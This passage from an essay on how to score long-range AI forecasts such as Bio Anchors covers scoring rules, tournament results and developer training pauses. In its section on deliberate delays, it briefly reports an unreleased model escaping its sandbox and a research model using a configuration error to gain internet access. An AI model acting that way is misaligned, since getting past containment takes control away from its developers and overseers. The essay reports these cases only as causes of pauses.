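The study's questions about nuclear war are a closer parallel to forecasts of TAI. Specialists gave war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if a war had occurred between 1997 and 2007, the specialists scored worse. For forecasts of catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises tiny probabilities when the event happens.

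Forecasters can also be scored on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that have resolved so far. The question about the International Mathematical Olympiad separates the forecasters much better than the absence of TAI does. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level as early as it did, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Both were far too low, but the result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7.

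Such questions help with long-range forecasts only if they are related to the long-term outcome. *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls for tournaments that hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while they also answer questions about human survival. But in the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most and least accurate groups differed little in accuracy, so 38 questions may have been too few to reveal a connection. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

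### Misleading matches and misses

A forecast can match the outcome because its errors cancel, as Cotra's did for training compute in 2025. Tetlock and colleagues describe how this could also happen when people start with too high a probability for five years but barely raise it for the later periods, so that they might still score well over 25 years.

The high and low anchors in Bio Anchors also roughly cancel, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* leaves open whether that reflects a sound method or good luck. Averaging is often sound, and in the institute's tournament the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging works best when people make independent mistakes. One person set all the weights in Bio Anchors, so her biases could have affected every anchor.

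Forecasters can also be right for the wrong reason. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits Crox's prediction about unreleased models, but the company withheld it because of safety tests, not for the financial reasons he gave. A score based only on the outcome gives him full credit, though his explanation may not help predict the next case.

Shifting definitions are an old problem. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 and asks whether a program that beats people at chess would count. Since 2020 Cotra has moved from TAI to remote work, self-sufficient AI and parity in AI research, so if one of her later forecasts came true, that wouldn't show whether the first had. One remedy is to name a judge, as the 2022 tournament did when it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1%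 chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids arguments over wording, but forecasters must then also predict that person's opinion.

Sometimes the measurement is less certain than the forecast. Researchers checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 had to do some guesswork because the available figures were incomplete, and algorithmic progress is far harder to measure than city populations. Cotra's rate implied a fourfold gain from 2020 to 2025. If methods improved 2.1-fold a year, her forecast was too low by one order of magnitude, and if they improved tenfold a year, it was too low by 4.4.

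Much of the criticism of Bio Anchors is also circular, because it judges the forecast by what people believe now. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander describes its conclusion as twenty years too late and approves of a corrected date because it "matches the current vibes". TAI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows how late the original date was. Cotra's date would look about right compared with the median of FRI's expert panel. If progress stalls and opinion moves back toward later dates, her score would improve without any change in her forecast.

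Finally, people can choose what to score after they know the results. The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Whether forecasters seem too cautious or too optimistic about technology therefore depends on whether someone scores only the AI questions or only the climate questions.

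Organisations that score themselves face a similar difficulty. When Open Philanthropy reviewed its staff's forecasts about grants, it warned that staff usually scored their own predictions and that the scored predictions were not a random sample. Selection can distort critics' records just as easily. Nostalgebraist gets credit for an aside about algorithmic progress because algorithmic progress turned out to matter. If chips had stopped improving instead, readers would be quoting his main argument, which was about Moore's law.

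### Delays by choice

Bio Anchors does not account for outside events that might halt AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Companies also began to slow some of their own work in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

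OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On September 12, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

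On November 30, in a sequel to his September essay, Amodei disclosed a longer delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft, and that no incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

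Amodei also suggested that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

These delays are tiny on the scale of Bio Anchors. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a six-week delay would set one developer's effective compute back by a factor of about 1.4. Mandatory waits would matter more for the takeoff model. If takeoff ran through four generations of models, each used to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would add 8 to 12 months. That is a third or less of Davidson's median of three years, but the added time would rule out most of the takeoffs he expected to finish within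 a few months.

How a deliberate delay should count depends partly on what the forecaster claimed. On a strict reading, a forecast that assumes no interruption becomes void once one happens, so nobody could ever score Bio Anchors. That would be too generous, because Cotra later wrote that its results had been close to her overall probabilities. Counting every delay as an error, however, would penalise her for laws or treaties that the model was not designed to predict.

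The cause of a delay also matters. A forecast of technical progress ought to allow for technical problems, such as a failed experiment or a model escaping and its developer stopping training in response. A government ban on large training runs would be an outside event. Anthropic's delay falls somewhere between the two. There was no incident, but the company chose to delay because its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model.

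An adjustment would also require a reliable figure for the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. A six-week delay may also set progress back by less than six weeks, because other research continues.

One workable method is to score each forecast twice, as Tetlock and colleagues did in the study of political forecasts. They scored forecasts against the actual outcomes, then rescored them as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, which they considered a plausible near miss. The specialists' advantage hardly changed (from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), so it didn't depend on that one outcome. A TAI forecast could likewise be scored against the actual date and again against that date minus documented delays. If the two scores favour different forecasters, the result is inconclusive.

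The second score should limit how much it adjusts for an interruption, because forecasters who miss will be tempted to blame the interruption. Tetlock and colleagues describe how both believers and sceptics about long-range forecasting can explain away almost any result. Subtracting no more than the interruption's documented length would prevent most of this, since a six-week delay could then account for only six weeks of a ten-year error.

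For long delays, forecasters would do better to estimate the chance of an interruption in advance. A reader pointed out to Cotra in 2022 that if regulation delayed TAI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no slowdown would have omitted one of the biggest influences on the date. If a forecaster gives TAI a 50% chance by 2040 without interruption, and gives a 20% chance to an interruption that pushes it past 2040, the overall chance is 40%. Others can score the 40% whatever governments do, and still examine the 50% separately.

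### A scheme for scoring such reports

Scoring a report's inputs, near-term predictions, structure and headline date separately makes most of these difficulties easier to handle.

| Part | What to compare | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | projected and measured levels and growth rates, one input at a time | every year, as far as developers publish data |
| Near-term outputs | probabilities of dated events, with a Brier or logarithmic score | as each date passes, once there are dozens of questions |
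| Structure | observed results and what the model gives when supplied with measured inputs | when the model predicts something observable before TAI |
| Headline | probability of TAI by fixed dates, with a logarithmic score | mainly when TAI arrives, or after several decades without it |

Cotra's 2025 input projections were off by 0.3 orders of magnitude for spending and 0.4 for FLOP per dollar, in opposite directions. If methods improved threefold a year, her projection for algorithmic progress was off by 1.8. Each error should be compared with that of a simple baseline. Copying the 16-month halving time from her main source would have given an error of 1.3 for algorithmic progress, so the unadjusted trend would have been more accurate than her estimate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to do better than a rule that extended the current trend.

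Scoring near-term outputs requires many questions chosen before anyone knows the answers. Bio Anchors supplied almost none, so any near-term score for it would rest on predictions that other people have read into the draft.

A model's structure can be tested before the final event only if the model predicts something that should happen earlier. Davidson's takeoff model does, and its prediction for the low end of its automation curve has already proved wrong. Bio Anchors makes no comparable prediction, so it is harder to test and could not have failed in the same way.

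The four scores shouldn't be added together, because a lucky match in one part could hide an error in another. A total would also require weights, which somebody could adjust to reach the verdict they wanted.

### What Cotra could have stated in 2020

A few probabilities for the inputs would have helped most with scoring. Suppose Cotra had given a 10% chance to methods improving more than twofold a year until 2025, and a critic had given 40%. If measurements converged on threefold, the result would favour the critic by a factor of four, which is much stronger evidence between the two than six years without TAI.

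She could also have named the measurement that would decide each question. For algorithmic progress, that might have been the compute needed to match GPT-3's score on a particular set of tests, excluding models trained on another model's output. For spending, she would have needed a rule for secret training runs, such as using the median estimate of several outside researchers.

Some of the draft's examples were nearly testable predictions. One was its estimate for a model that learns unfamiliar video games. If the draft had specified a set of games, a date and a probability, readers could have tested its formula years before anyone could train a transformative model.

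The forecast needed a test for TAI that outsiders could apply. The 2022 tournament's threshold of 15% economic growth in a single year is easy to check. But such growth might come years after the technology, so the forecast would also have needed an estimate of the delay between training the model and the growth. A list of interruptions that would count as outside events, with a probability for each, would have covered the pauses of 2026.

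The draft could also have included rules for revision, such as how far the median would move if the largest training run in 2025 cost under $100 million or over $5 billion. Readers could then have checked in 2025 whether Cotra's revisions followed from the evidence she had said would matter.

Muehlhauser warned that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast can require a lot of skill and effort, and Cotra was still changing her numbers when she posted the draft. She published year-by-year paths for spending and prices, so anyone can score those inputs, but she had no fixed date for a review and nobody outside the organisation to carry it out. Muehlhauser had found in 2019 that the people who made or paid for even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had apparently never checked the forecasts.
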